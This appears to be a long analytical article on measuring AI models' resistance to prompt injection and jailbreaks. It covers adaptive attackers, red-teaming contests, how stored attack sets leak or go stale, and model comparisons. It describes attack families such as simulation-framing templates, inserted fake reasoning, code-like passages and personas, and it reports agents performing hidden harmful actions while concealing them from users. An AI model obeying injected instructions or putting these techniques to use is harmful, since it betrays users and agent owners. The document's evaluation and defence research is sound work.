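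The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles and ran 945 contests. When they counted only the attacker's first message, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. With all 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising at the end. (An abstract for the machine learning conference ICML gives 8.3% to 19.0%, which Jain and colleagues have since revised.)

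Having 15 tries does not by itself explain the increase. In three of the scenarios, the researchers gave 15 tries both to attackers that could see their earlier attempts and to attackers that could not. Those that could see them won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the remaining difference of 11 to 0 is still far larger than chance would explain.

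The results depended heavily on which model attacked.

| Attacker | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

Gemini looks exactly as robust as GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 is the attacker, but more than three times as vulnerable when Gemini is the attacker. Each attacker-defender pair covers only 105 contests, so the smaller differences may be noise. The three attackers also found different weaknesses. Together, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks on each defender as the best single attacker did, though with three times as many contests.

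A single average hides weaknesses specific to one model. Claude and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, but in a scenario about keeping a previous user's secret, Claude lost 9 of 15 contests and GPT-5.4 lost 1. In larger follow-up tests with the same three attackers, Claude lost 30 of 60 and GPT-5.4 lost 6. Gemini was weak in the scientific paper scenario, where it lost 26 of 60 and Claude lost none.

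Jain and colleagues then stored the successful attack sequences and replayed them. The sequences worked 67.2% of the time on the model they had originally worked against, but 11.8% of the time on the other two models. No developer had trained on them in the meantime, so stored attacks can lose most of their effectiveness just because the target is different.

### Shade and other learned attackers

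Developers have begun to publish results from automated attackers. The most prominent is Shade, made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's tests and safeguards, describes using Shade in coding environments. The attacker first practises on the 40 test scenarios against earlier models. It then attacks the latest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

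| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with detectors | Scenarios broken with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, without extended reasoning | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 4.11% | 26 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, without extended reasoning | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, with extended reasoning | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
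| Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The detectors inspect outside material, such as a file or a web page, before the model acts on it. An attacker with 200 tries broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, about a third, even though only 0.56% of attempts succeeded. The table is more informative with both rates, because the rate per attempt alone would make the risk look negligible. If the successes had been spread evenly across scenarios, the attacker would have broken about 27, so the remaining weakness is concentrated in particular scenarios.

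Anthropic describes this as a test that favours the attacker, which is true of the scenarios. But the attacker learned on earlier models, so the test does not measure what it could do after practising on Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was one of those earlier models, the attacker had trained against it but not against Opus 5. In the replay experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks worked almost six times as often on their original target, which suggests that this difference in training can matter a great deal. Shade's success rate fell by more than that between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, by a factor of about 13 with extended reasoning and about 43 without it, so Opus 5 is probably more robust. The two tests are too different, however, to calculate how much of the drop is due to transfer.

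Later models have kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a set of stored attacks from Gray Swan. How Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 compare also depends on the test. Sonnet 5 did slightly better against Shade, but Gray Swan's stored attacks succeeded within 15 tries 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5.

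Adaptive attackers evidently don't always tell models apart better than stored attacks do, perhaps partly because Shade's success rates on these models are already close to zero. The stored attacks also cover more kinds of software, and Haiku 5.5 was still vulnerable to them mostly when operating graphical interfaces.

A success rate of zero is even harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if the true success rate were about 2%, the same attacker could fail in 129 similar scenarios. A different attacker could do much better, as the search attack did on GPT-5 Mini after the template had failed everywhere. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discusses an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts.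 He thinks the developers' training against injections is working but warns that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that the next attacker will fail. Opus 4.6 gave away a secret in half of the 60 larger-scale contests that Jain and colleagues ran, although it didn't have the explicit security rules that the assistant's owner had written.

Developers also have their own attackers, such as those Google DeepMind used on Gemini 2.5. A developer can give its attacker unlimited queries and build it from a model that hasn't been trained to refuse. Nasr and colleagues started their reinforcement learning attacker from such a model, which outsiders often can't get.

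### How an attacker goes stale

If an evaluator keeps an automated attacker instead of a fixed set of attacks, a leaked prompt does little damage, because the attacker can write another. This advantage weakens if a developer has the attacker, or has built a similar one, because the developer can then train against everything it tends to produce.

Nasr and colleagues warn defenders against making it their goal to beat these particular attacks. They cite earlier research on image classifiers, in which training on a fixed set of attacks quickly failed against adaptive ones. Generating new attacks against the current model throughout training worked better, but it made models robust only to the types of attack used. A developer that trains this way against a known attacker would improve its model's defenses, but a test with the same attacker would overstate how well the model resists other types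 of attack.

How quickly this happens should depend on whether the attacker keeps learning. An attacker that only reuses what it learned on older models has fixed tactics that a developer can prepare for. One that revises its attempts during the test can drop tactics that no longer work. It is still limited by its underlying language model's abilities and by refusals, which Jain and colleagues note sometimes happen with attacker models.

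It is also unclear how often these attackers find a new attack family rather than new wording for an old one. In their ICML abstract, Jain and colleagues report very low text similarity, 0.02 to 0.14, between their attacks and those in existing benchmarks. This is weak evidence of new mechanisms, because a forged remark in a paper review would share few words with a request for weapon instructions even if both relied on the same trick. In the revised paper, they claim only that the sampled texts differ. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with their three text-based defenses in place and the types that succeeded without them, so the attackers could apparently get past these defenses with familiar methods.

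Familiar methods are enough to expose a weak defense. They become a problem later, when developers have covered the known families. The attacker's success rate then falls towards zero, and the evaluator can't tell whether the model is robust or the attacker has run out of ideas. A first check is to let the attacker practise on the new model:

decay of the attacker = success rate after practice on the new model − success rate before it,

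with the same number of attempts in both tests. A large difference means that the stored attacker has gone stale and the lower figure should not be trusted. A small difference is ambiguous, because the practice may have failed to produce any new ideas. Only an attacker of a different kind, such as a group of skilled people, can settle that.

Adaptive tests also expose private attacks faster than fixed ones. With 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, one Shade test sends a model 8,000 attacks. The search by Nasr and colleagues could send up to 64,000 queries for each combination of model and defense. On a hosted model, the developer's logs would contain the failed attacks, the successful ones and the steps between them. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a test of this size reveals every family of attacks the attacker used.

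Updating the attacker can keep the test from going stale, but if the attacker improves between two tests, the newer model faces a harder test than the older one did. Gray Swan's marketing page, *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack*, promises that its attacker, Shade, automatically incorporates new threats and draws on more than 1.8 million attempts from the company's competitions.

### Comparing models that faced different attacks

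Adaptive testing gives up the simplest form of comparison, in which every model receives the same prompts. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) object that automated attackers produce different prompts for different models under inconsistent computing budgets. Small changes in the set-up can also change the success rate substantially. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, for example, giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds reduced the attackers' success rate in three scenarios from 57.4% to 31.5%. In a related competition where every participant had to use the same model, the software that participants built around it changed the defenders' results by up to 26.5 points.

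This doesn't matter for some purposes. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each of 12 defenses could withstand a determined attacker, and one reliable attack is enough to show that a defense can't. They didn't need to rank the defenses, but a developer that wants to know whether its new model is safer than its old one has to compare the two.

An adaptive test can hold the attacker and its budget constant instead of the prompts. It then measures what a particular attacker can achieve against each model in, say, 15 rounds. To compare models released at different times, the evaluator has to keep a copy of the attacker and run it on both models, or run an updated attacker on both. Franco's comparison of Anthropic models lacked this control. Using several attackers reduces the risk that the results are skewed by one that happens to work especially well against a particular target, as Gemini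 did against itself in the contests above.

Testing models on identical prompts can be unfair, because the prompts were made with a particular model in mind. When Jain and colleagues replayed attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4, they worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. Attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An evaluator who stored one of these collections would rate its original target as the weaker model, partly because the attacks were found using that model. Anthropic similarly cautions that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on Gray Swan's stored attacks are not directly comparable with those of other models, since participants had used Gemini 3.1 Pro to find the attacks.

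### A fixed set that can be replaced

As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues use automated attackers to build a test but give every model the same finished prompts.

1. The evaluator starts with plain harmful requests, in this case 200 from a public benchmark called HarmBench.
2. Existing attack algorithms rewrite each request while running against a few development models. Zhang and colleagues used four small open models and eight published algorithms, four for single messages and four for longer conversations.
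3. The rewritten prompts form a large pool of candidates, and the evaluator counts how many development models each one breaks.
4. A selection rule picks a set of fixed size, here 500 prompts. The simplest rule takes those that broke the most development models.

How the attacks are selected matters as much as the attacks themselves. On ten models not used to build the set, the selected single-message attacks succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for a random draw from the same pool and 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests. In a wider test on 13 models, the set's success rate on ten of them was higher than its average on the development models. The 13 included newer and larger models and OpenAI's o1, so attacks that break several small open models often work on much more capable ones.

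A set can be too strong to be useful for ranking. The strongest set clearly separated 32 of the 45 pairs among the ten models, compared with 39 for the random draw. If nearly every prompt breaks nearly every model, the scores bunch together at the top, as they did near zero on Scale's leaderboard. A set chosen by spreading the prompts evenly over the 200 requests separated 38 pairs, and its prompts still succeeded 73.3% of the time.

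The set is easy to replace because the evaluator only has to run the procedure again. When Zhang and colleagues reran it and excluded every prompt from the first set, only 4 of the 45 pairs among the ten models changed order. Removing all Llama or all Gemma models from the development group also made little difference, even to the scores of other models from the same family. An evaluator could therefore replace a leaked set without changing the rankings much.

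The new set might not be fresh, because it would come from the same published algorithms as the leaked one. A developer that had trained on the first set would have seen examples from every attack family in the second, and it could also run the algorithms itself. Training a model on one set and measuring how it does on the replacement would test this directly. Given what Peng and colleagues found, the replacement would probably lose much of its value along with the original unless the evaluator added new algorithms. Zhang and colleagues designed the procedure to make such additions easy, and their set became more effective as they used more algorithms and more development models.

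The method also searches for attacks that work on many models, so it will tend to miss weaknesses peculiar to one, such as Claude's trouble with the previous user's secret. Its results may be most misleading for the models that do best. Zhang and colleagues write that their set succeeded more than 60% of the time on every held-out model, but their ranking table gives only 7.0% for one of them, Llama3-8B-RR, which ranked first for safety. The name matches a public version of Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers. If it is that model, Nasr and colleagues retested its defense, and their reinforcement learning attacker broke it on every HarmBench request. The two studies used different judges and may have used different versions of the model, but that can hardly explain a gap of 93 points. An evaluator with limited resources could use a distilled set to rank many models, then run adaptive attacks on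 the ones at the top.

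## Gray Swan's competitions and the division of their attack data

Automated attackers tend to reuse the methods they started with, so a test that relies on them eventually needs new ideas from people. Gray Swan, the company that makes Shade, gets these ideas from public contests on a website called the Arena, where anyone can attack AI models for prize money. After each contest, the company has to decide which attacks to give developers to help them fix their models and which to hold back for later tests.

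### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark

Gray Swan's first large contest in attacking AI agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The models played agents in 44 simulated settings. In one, the agent was a medical clerk who must not reveal one patient's records to another. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every setting.

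The researchers turned these successes into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They used a stricter AI judge to remove doubtful cases, then sampled up to five attacks for each of the 968 combinations of 22 models and 44 settings. This produced 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so at most 28 combinations had no usable attack.

The benchmark was very hard at first. It was tested on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per setting broke the agent in 20% to 60% of settings, and ten attacks broke most models in nearly all of them. Zou and colleagues planned to publish the test cases, keep the leaderboard private to prevent overfitting, and update the attacks through later competitions.

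Attack success rates had fallen a long way by November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, while rates for rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro went as high as 92%. The article doesn't name the benchmark, but it is probably ART, because Zou and colleagues also reported results for the same numbers of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual rate was far lower, so Opus 4.5 probably resisted almost everything in some settings and was still weak in others. The benchmark could still separate models when the attacker had many tries, even though the best single-attempt score was getting close to zero.

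Some of the fall could be decay, since attempts on hosted models had passed through the developers' servers in spring and developers had months to learn from them. But attacks also succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's next contest, in which participants wrote new attacks, so training on ART's prompts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a December talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) said that recent models were making "incredible progress" on such benchmarks.

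The regular updates to ART apparently didn't happen. Gray Swan's paper on the next contest lists ART as having no updates in its table of existing benchmarks. The company started a new series instead.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first contest in that series. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email and online shops, agents that write code, and agents that operate a graphical interface. In each scenario, the participant wrote text for one fixed place in the material the agent reads, such as the body of a marketing email.

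In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply. In total, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates understate how often the agents obeyed an attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases also passed the judge that assessed its reply. Other conditions favoured the attackers. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off guard classifiers, so the results apply to the models alone and may differ for products built on them.

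### A steady supply of successes

Successes grew roughly in line with attempts on all 13 models. If each model had had only a few weaknesses, participants would have used them up and the curves would have flattened. An evaluator who needed more working attacks on these models could apparently have obtained them by paying for more attempts. Some curves became steeper after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because participants had found a good method and were reusing it.

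Competitions can, however, keep producing successful prompts without producing new attack families. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only if the text was identical, so a successful attack with one changed word counted as another success. The supply also depended on a small group, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

A large number of successful attacks can mean little. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies in 40 situations where simple attacks had broken the original model. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained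 on the larger collection in 19 situations and the other copy in 11. The test is small, but three of the four set-ups gave the same pattern. The researchers attribute it at least partly to the way the tools tend to reword a trick that works.

A curve showing how many attempts it took to find each new family of attacks would be more useful to the owner of a private attack set. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies but do not give such a curve. If most families appeared in the first few days, more prize money would mainly have paid for new wordings of attacks from known families.

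Three weeks are also too short to measure decay. The contest tested the same models throughout, except for GPT-5.1, which was added for the last wave, and Dziemian and colleagues describe no attempt by developers to repair the models during the contest. A developer that retrained a guard classifier every week could have bent the curves downwards. The last wave also added new scenarios, which gave participants fresh targets when they might have been running out of ideas for the old ones. The straight lines are good evidence that participants don't exhaust the weaknesses of unrepaired models in three weeks, but they don't show how long any one attack keeps working.

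### What a success costs

The contest had a prize pool of $40,000, which comes to

$40,000 / 8,648 ≈ $4.60 per successful attack.

The earlier contest paid less per successful attack. Gray Swan (2025) reports $171,800 in prizes for 62,000 successes, or about $2.80 each. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the later contest used newer models and usually required the agent to hide what it had done. The later contest also allowed only indirect injections, which should have made attacks cheaper, since these had succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in the earlier contest, compared with 5.7% for direct chat attacks.

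The cost of a successful attack also varies widely between models. If the prize money is spread evenly over all attempts, each attempt cost about 15 cents, a success against Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $2, and one against Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $29. An evaluator testing the most robust models therefore has to pay far more than the $4.60 average for each useful attack, and the price will rise if models improve.

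Besides funding the prizes, Gray Swan had to design 41 scenarios with its partners, run the website, and pay for the models and the AI judge. In the 2025 contest, government experts ruled on appeals against the automated judgments. Participants also contributed a lot of cheap labour. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles a security engineer who took part in more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He began because he enjoyed breaking the models. A contest paying professional rates for everyone's time would be much more expensive.

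Even with these costs included, the price per success does not measure the cost of keeping a test useful, because most successes are probably variants of known methods. The relevant figure would be the cost of finding a family of attacks that developers have not yet covered, and the published totals don't give enough information to calculate it.

### Who receives which attacks

Gray Swan divided the results among four groups.

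| Recipient | Material |
|---|---|
| The public | The test kit without the attacks, and 95 attacks on one open model, Qwen3 VL 235B |
| Partner labs | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| UK AI Security Institute and US CAISI | All data from the contest |
| Anyone who asks | An evaluation with the curated set of 2,679 attacks |

In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post on Gray Swan's website, Dziemian (2026) explains that the labs receive their share to train defenses, while the held-out portion "preserves benchmark integrity for future evaluations". The two government institutes can run the complete benchmark themselves, so someone outside the company can check its results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the centre will also use the data to advise on future contests and improve its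 own measurements.

The 95 public attacks were safe to publish because none of them transferred to a closed model. For the same reason, they are useless for comparing closed models, which would all have scored zero when Gray Swan chose the attacks. Outsiders can mainly use them to check that the test kit works.

#### How much of the set the labs hold

The curated set contains up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. Dziemian and colleagues list how many of these attacks were on each model, so readers can calculate how much of the set each partner lab should have received. Of the 2,679 attacks, 957 were on the four open-weight models, including Meta's SecAlign 70B, and every partner gets those.

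| Lab | Found on its own closed models | Found on open-weight models | Held out from the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 587 | 957 | 1,135 (42%) |
| Anthropic | 337 | 957 | 1,385 (52%) |
| OpenAI | 272 | 957 | 1,450 (54%) |
| Meta | 0 | 957 | 1,722 (64%) |

Between a third and more than half of the curated set is therefore not held out from these labs. A single score for the whole set mixes attacks the lab could have trained on with attacks Gray Swan withheld from it, as Scale's combined FORTRESS score does.

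The held-out attacks may also have reached the labs through their servers. To study transfer, Gray Swan ran the curated set against all 13 models, except for the graphical scenarios on three models that cannot process images. When a model ran on its developer's servers, this sent the attacks to the developer before the paper came out. The developer could find them in its logs more easily than usual, because the public test kit contains the scenarios around them. Dziemian and colleagues don't say whether the labs agreed not to keep or use this traffic. There is no evidence that any lab searched for the attacks, but each later run of the set on a hosted model gives the developer another opportunity to do so.

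#### Other uses of the data

According to Forbes, Gray Swan also uses attack data from the Arena to train two of its own products, Shade and a filter called Cygnal that it sells to companies. Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and 11 system cards for leading models mention the company.

Some developers train a model on material from Gray Swan and also have Gray Swan test it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, says that the safety training for its model Beam included synthetic jailbreak data from Gray Swan and prompt injection scenarios sourced partly from Gray Swan. Reflection then commissioned Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade. The report doesn't say that any test attacks were in the training data. But if Gray Swan drew on the same Arena techniques for both the training data and the tests, Beam may have been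 trained on the same families of attacks used to test it, even if no individual prompt appeared in both.

Bansal and Maini's objection to Scale, that it sells training data to developers whose models it ranks, therefore also applies to Gray Swan. When it announced a public tracker of model safety in December, Gray Swan (2026) said that it pays for its public evaluations itself, has full editorial control over the findings and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. These precautions reduce the risk of deliberate favouritism, but a customer's model could still score better because it was trained on similar attacks.

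### Whether the held-out attacks still work

A held-out attack is useful only if it can break models other than the one it was written for. In the transfer test, success rates for the curated set ranged from 2.5% to 53%.

| Model | Success rate in the contest | Attacks contributed to the set | Success rate of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 44 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the contest | 0 | 16% |
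| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 211 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 344 | 45% |

The rates on this set evidently differ enough to distinguish these models. They are much higher than the rates in the contest because the set contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

Attacks that had succeeded against a model did not always work again on that model. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on a rerun was at least 50%, and this rate rather than 100% is the baseline for tests of later models. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, so the rerun rates are less precise than an evaluator would want.

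Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, offers a first test of the set on a newer model. The set's success rate on it was 29 points lower than on Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because 344 of the attacks had been found using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again on that model, the set's 45% success rate there would require about 37% of the other 2,335 attacks to have worked too. On Gemini 3 Pro, at most about 18% of those 2,335 can have worked. The success rate of attacks found using other models therefore fell by at least half from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

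Exposure to these particular attacks probably doesn't explain the improvement. The contest took place in the last quarter of 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro was already available when Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 that November, so Google would have had very little time to train on the contest's attacks. It could still have trained on similar attacks from earlier contests.

#### Why the set is least useful for the best models

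Attacks transfer mostly from robust models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work on weaker models.

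This creates a problem for the tiered release, because Anthropic receives the attacks that work best on its models. The set's 2.5% success rate on Opus 4.5 corresponds to about 67 successes. At least 22 came from attacks found on Opus 4.5 itself, given the rerun rate of at least 50%, and at least 18 came from attacks found on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which transferred to every model at least 12% of the time. At most about 27 came from all other attacks, including the 1,385 held out from Anthropic. The held-out attacks therefore succeeded no more than about 2% of the time on Opus 4.5, before Anthropic could have learned anything from the contest. A successor could improve on that rate by at most about two points, which is too little to measure either progress or decay.

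For OpenAI, the held-out part is a better test because it includes the 337 attacks found on Claude models. The ones found on Opus 4.5 had a high success rate on every other model. Dividing the data this way therefore gives most labs a useful test, but the test is weak for the lab with the most robust model.

The division also makes a better measurement of decay possible. When a partner lab releases a new model, Gray Swan or one of the institutes could calculate

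extra fall = fall in success rate on attacks the lab received − fall on attacks held out from it,

with both falls expressed as percentages of the old model's rerun rate, since the two groups start at different levels. A large extra fall would suggest that the lab had learned its share of the attacks without becoming equally resistant to the rest. Labs could serve as controls for one another, because OpenAI doesn't receive the attacks on Claude models and Anthropic doesn't receive those on GPT models. A small extra fall would be harder to interpret. The new model might be more robust in general, but the lab might also have learned the families in the held-out part from its own share.

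### One template on nine models

Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups of nearly identical texts. The largest group has 63 attacks, all by one participant, that present the agent's task as part of a simulation. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models.

Partner labs almost certainly receive examples of an attack that works on so many models. OpenAI receives the attacks on six models, its own two and the four open-weight ones. Only seven models are outside its share, so a template that broke nine models must have broken at least two whose attacks OpenAI can read. By the same reasoning, Anthropic must have examples from at least three models. Meta receives only attacks on the open-weight models, so the count doesn't guarantee that it has an example. But the researchers noticed that successes against two of these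 models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply when participants discovered templates of this kind, so Meta very probably has examples too.

If prompt injections behave like the jailbreaks in Peng and colleagues' experiment, a lab can use the examples in its share to prepare for the held-out versions of this template. The held-out part would then test models against new wordings from a known family of attacks.

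Some attack families are harder to find. Three of the five that the researchers describe worked on only five or six models, so a particular lab's share of the data might not include them. Families that work on only one closed model, if any exist, are the best protected from other labs but the least useful for comparing models.

The paper reveals much about the families because it describes all 27 strategies and gives a simplified example of each. It is less clear how much a developer can learn from these descriptions. The strategies' success rates ranged only from 1.6% to 4.3%, so the choice of strategy explained little of why some attacks worked and others failed. The labs receive full examples of successful attacks, which are probably more useful for training.

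A lab may also discover the same families of attacks by itself. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena to evaluate GPT-Red, its automated attacker. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. An early version of GPT-Red found a method that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time by inserting fake reasoning for the model to continue. OpenAI has trained its released models on GPT-Red's attacks since GPT-5.3, and the method now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

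Fake reasoning was also the most successful strategy in Gray Swan's contest. If the two methods are essentially the same, Gray Swan's held-out attacks of this type probably lost much of their effect on OpenAI's models, and would have even if Gray Swan had shared none of its attack data.

### The later rounds

Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to update the benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. The contests continued, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists Arena rounds for the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026, which is more often than the quarterly schedule Gray Swan had aimed for.

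Publication has been slower, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* page shows no report on a new round between the March 2026 post and mid-August. Outsiders have learned about the newer attacks mainly from the scores that developers publish. In July, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. That set must come from a later round than the one in the paper, because Anthropic says participants had used Gemini 3.1 Pro to find the attacks, which was not among the original 13 models.

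The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the Claude models, but 28 scenarios are probably too few to rank Opus 5 above Mythos 5. Since Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same attacks, the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% isn't due to a change in the test. However, Anthropic may have received its share of the attacks from this or earlier rounds before it finished training Opus 5.

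GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% is also much worse than its result against OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded on 0.05% of attempts, which would amount to about 0.7% over 15 independent tries. The gap is what one would expect if OpenAI's training had worked best against the attacker it trained on, but it doesn't measure decay, because direct and indirect injections are different tests. It is still a good reason to test a model with attacks that its developer did not produce.

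The December tracker shows an even wider range. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, prompt injections succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia had developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Gray Swan, but its model's last place does not suggest favouritism. As with the July set, the scores separate weak models from strong ones much better than they separate the leaders from each other.

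An old public attack can no longer do even that for many models. Reflection tested 11 open-weight models with a single template from AgentDojo, and six of them carried out the attacker's instruction in at most 1.2% of cases. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 never did so in 949 episodes. Its successor's rate on the Gray Swan tracker is 64.7%, but that set-up is different and uses up to 15 attacks, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, a reader with only the AgentDojo result would have thought Moonshot AI had nearly solved the problem.

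Attackers' methods also seem to be changing. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter warned that attackers now write long passages resembling code, which models treat as genuine instructions. If this is a new family of attacks and not a longer version of the fake system messages common in the earlier contests, the later rounds include a kind of attack that a lab could not have learned about from its share of the 2025 data.

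Frequent rounds make progress harder to track, because each has different scenarios, models and attacks. Gray Swan could include the same few old open-weight models in every round for comparison. If attackers in a new round broke the old models as often as before and the new ones less often, the new models would be more resistant to the kinds of attack people could find at the time.

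## New attacks for each test: FAR.AI and the government institutes

An evaluator can also test models without a stored attack set. Its experts attack each new model with whatever they can devise, then report how much effort it took to break the model. This is most useful when attack success rates are close to zero, because two models may resist every stored attack equally well even though an expert could break one in ten minutes and the other only after a full day.

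The nonprofit FAR.AI measures this effort in dollars, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published it in expert hours. Both look for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests of one kind, such as requests about chemical weapons, so an attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI launched a public ranking of safeguards in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind it. The researchers attacked four hosted models with requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

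The researchers broke jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, such as giving the model a persona or encoding the request. Most came from papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million permitted ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. None of the attacks adapts to the model's answers. Testing has three stages.

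1. The researchers try each attack on eight requests from a domain and drop it there if it works on fewer than four.
2. They try the remaining attacks on 24 other requests and keep those that work on at least half.
3. They run what is left on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
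|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

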